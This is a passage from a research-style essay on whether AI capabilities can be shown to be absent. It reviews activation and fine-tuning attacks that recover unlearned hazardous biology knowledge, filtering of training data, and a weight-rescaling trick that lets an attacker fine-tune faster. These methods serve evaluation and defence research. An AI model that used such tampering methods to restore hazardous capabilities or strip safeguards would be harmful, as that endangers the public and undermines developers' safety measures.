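Since a host can make any model print any text, absence under intervention has to exclude interventions that contain the answer, just as the existence claim does. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate by changing activations. He chose a text in advance and searched for a change to the activations of the first few tokens that would make the model continue with exactly that text. Changing the activations of a single token could dictate up to about 100 tokens of output. He found that the longest text he could dictate followed a simple rule:

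longest text = κ × f × a ÷ n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker changes, f is the fraction of each activation vector that the attacker uses, κ is a constant that depends on the model, and n is the number of prompts that the same change has to work on, each with its own target text.

If κ is 100 and the attacker changes one whole vector, they can get 100 tokens of text from one prompt, 10 tokens from each of ten prompts, or one token from each of 100 prompts. The total is always 100 because the attacker is storing the answers in the change, which can hold only a limited amount.

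Directional ablation has no such limit, because the model produces the content of the replies. An intervention therefore elicits a capability if one fixed change works across many requests whose answers the attacker did not have. If the attacker needed the answers to construct the change, the intervention supplies them. Fort's single fixed change works on 100 prompts, but he had all 100 target texts beforehand, so it supplies those texts rather than eliciting a capability.

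Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) accounted for this distinction in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They optimised every attack to work on any prompt, so that they could attribute success to the model's abilities rather than to an answer they had forced it to give.

The test has a gap, because a host can supply a method as well as an answer. Someone who adds a squaring routine to a network that never learned to square will get correct answers that nobody had worked out beforehand. Something similar is possible in transformers, at least in theory. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) studied soft prompts, freely chosen vectors that the host places ahead of the request. They proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given a suitable soft prompt.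 They also constructed sets of examples that no soft prompt of any length can make a given single layer memorise.

For trained models, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that such prompts can bring out skills a model already has but can't teach it substantially new ones. It adds that for the largest models it may be hard to say what counts as new. In practice, researchers can run the same search on a comparison model that never learned the subject. If the search works equally well there, the intervention supplies the skill.

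### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Unlearned models often do badly on questions about the removed subject, so the capability is absent in ordinary use. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. They also found that training on unrelated text restored almost all of the original performance.

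Che and colleagues used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B, saving several versions with each, and attacked 65 models in all. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from some of the methods, where guessing scores 25 per cent:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
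|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (Circuit Breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting appeared to have removed the knowledge almost completely when the model was tested only with prompts, but fine-tuning with at most 16 steps and 128 examples recovered most of it. TAR resisted fine-tuning, but its model scored only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original, so it could barely hold a conversation.

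So little training could hardly have taught a model the whole subject, but the attacks don't strictly rule out that it taught some of it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule that out. They had a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. If a model had really lost those 157 facts, retraining on the others would not improve its score.

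After unlearning, the retrained models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method tested, provided that the model had learned the facts in its original training and unlearning had left its other abilities largely intact. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would produce a recovery rate well above zero but nowhere near 88 per cent, so the unlearning had hidden the facts and left most of them in the weights.

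Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. A fact has been removed from a model if the mutual information between the weights and the fact is zero. For example, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 if its weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. The definition applies only to facts that a model can't infer from the rest of what it knows.

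### Training without the hazardous material

Data filtering avoids the problem of removing knowledge by preventing the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to weapons. Their full pipeline had three steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program searched the training data for those terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks.
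3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version left out the classifier and dropped every document with at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

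O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data for comparison. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as this one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so a model's score can overstate what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a cloze format, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. On the cloze questions, the filtered models did no better than chance.

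One of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks tests absence under intervention. They used 32 questions to optimise a fixed change to the activations in five layers, then applied it to other questions. The change was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. If it had brought out hidden biology knowledge, the cloze scores should have risen too. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general skill at multiple-choice tests. This was only one kind of attack on fairly weak models, but the result is what one would expect if the models had no knowledge to elicit.

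They also fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents, and report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance for the full 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not change what the filtered models knew about biology.

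The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors. At the $5 an hour per processor assumed earlier, the computing cost was $170, which wouldn't deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and expect good training data to be harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those contain only relatively harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Nobody knows how much truly hazardous data an attacker would need.

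### What filtering doesn't cover

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers made the models worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

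This result doesn't show that the knowledge was in the weights, because the abstract supplied the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could simply read it. That is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a project that involves combining hundreds of papers, where a model could save an attacker a lot of work without having learned any of them in training.

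Filtering can also make little difference in the first place. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models not to refuse and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

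This is much weaker evidence than a comparison of two otherwise identical models, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways. It is also evidence about halving the datasets more than about the filter. A model trained on half as many papers about a subject still learns the subject, whereas the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed every document it flagged. Casper and colleagues conclude that results may depend on how developers filter the data. They add that model cards, which developers publish with a model, often omit how much data a filter removed.

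Some harms don't depend on specialist knowledge. Ordinary correspondence, for example, teaches a model most of what it needs to write a fraudulent letter. Removing toxic text from training data doesn't reliably produce a model that resists being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues found that one model trained this way wasn't consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason, since defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

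Casper and colleagues also leave open whether a model could work out hazardous knowledge from harmless documents that pass the filter, and whether larger models would need stricter filtering because they may learn more from each document.

### How quickly training can restore what is missing

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result by changing how the models store their attention weights. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. If the host multiplies the weights that produce the queries by 8 and divides those that produce the keys by 8, every dot product stays the same. The model's outputs therefore stay the same too, but fine-tuning changes the model at a different speed.

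A model with only two weights, whose output is a × b, shows why. One step of training changes the output by about

change ≈ −η × error × (a² + b²)

where η is the step size and the error is the output minus the desired value. With a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1 and the last factor is 2. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the output is still 1, but the last factor is about 64, so the same step moves the output 32 times as far.

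Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on another 100. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Model | Rescaling factor | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
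| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had trained on all the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance if an attacker can choose the scaling.

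The new questions support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling reduced the filtered model's deficit on them from 14.7 points to 6.0, and with only 100 questions, the remaining gap could be chance. These were also ordinary multiple-choice questions, on which a model can do fairly well by learning to prefer long answers. The researchers did not try the factor of 8 on the unfiltered model, which might also have learned faster. The runs were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. They do show that an attacker can speed up fine-tuning with one change to the weights that takes little compute, so a claim of resistance has to account for it. Repeating the longer attack with rescaling, and with cloze questions, would show how much of the original resistance remains.

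Rosati and colleagues' one-step example, mentioned earlier, shows why removing information can't guarantee slow recovery. A request x is either −1 or +1, and the correct answer is x. The model outputs a × x, but the developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The training error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then answers both requests correctly.

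The attacker's training example supplied the missing information, which was that the answer has the same sign as the request. One training step was enough because the network already did everything else the task required. Large models may often be in a similar position, since they can already read technical prose and do arithmetic before an attacker teaches them something new. In another of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a small language model with only general pretraining learned to tell two kinds of news story apart in about 75 steps. The same network with random weights still hadn't learned to after 1,000 steps.

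None of this shows that inference control alone can recover missing knowledge. The rescaling leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a host gains nothing from it unless they then train the model. The one-step example also relies on a training example that contains the answer. Rosati and colleagues state that their results don't remove the limits on what a host can extract during inference. If a model's weights would be the same whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, its activations would be the same too. A host who didn't already know the year could then do no better than guess, whatever intervention they used. A fact like this can therefore be completely absent under intervention, even if one sentence of training data would teach it.

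### Failed attacks as evidence of inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Some rest on inability, meaning the model couldn't do serious harm even if someone tried to make it do so. The usual evidence is that skilled people attacked the model and failed to bring out the dangerous capability.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes an argument of this kind. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues removed the larger model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The biology version had a web browser and extra training on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but it still did worse than human experts at that task. OpenAI concluded that neither version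 reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The model clearly knew a good deal of biology, so the conclusion is only that it fell below that threshold.

Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings for loads well above those they will carry. The comparison works best for a model on a company's own servers, where real attackers can only write prompts. In 64 of their 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own prompt attacks, which most of the team hadn't seen, fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore usually withstand prompts.

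When weights are released, testers have no margin over attackers, who can do everything the testers did and keep trying for years with newer methods. OpenAI tried to create one by assuming a large budget and using its own training methods, which most attackers don't have.

An argument from failed attacks depends on the premise that the attacks would have succeeded if the capability had been there. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a hidden capability or lacks it, and uses an attack that finds hidden capabilities 90 per cent of the time. If the attack fails, the probability that the capability is there falls from 50 per cent to

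0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9 per cent

A second failure would reduce it to about 1 per cent, but only if the two attacks fail independently. In practice they often fail together. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the success of their 11 attacks, so 11 failures are much weaker evidence than 11 independent failures would be.

The 90 per cent is also hard to justify. Deeb and Roger note that RMU, one of the unlearning methods in the table above, withstood many automated attacks before handwritten prompts broke it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may also miss a hidden ability when testers lack good demonstrations of the task, which would happen if the ability exceeded any human's. Failed attacks are therefore weakest as evidence of a missing ability when the model is most capable. Testers can also make the opposite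 mistake of crediting a model with an ability it doesn't have, because a model that agrees to everything but does it badly may lack the skill or may have lost it in the attack.

If a developer filtered the training data, the record of that data makes hidden knowledge less likely even before anyone attacks the model. If the developer also trained a matching unfiltered model, as in *Deep Ignorance*, testers can check their attacks on a model that has the knowledge. Suppose the knowledge is suppressed in the unfiltered model and an attack recovers it. If the same attack finds nothing in the filtered model, that is much stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent. Most developers don't train such a pair, which for a large model would mean paying for a second full training run.
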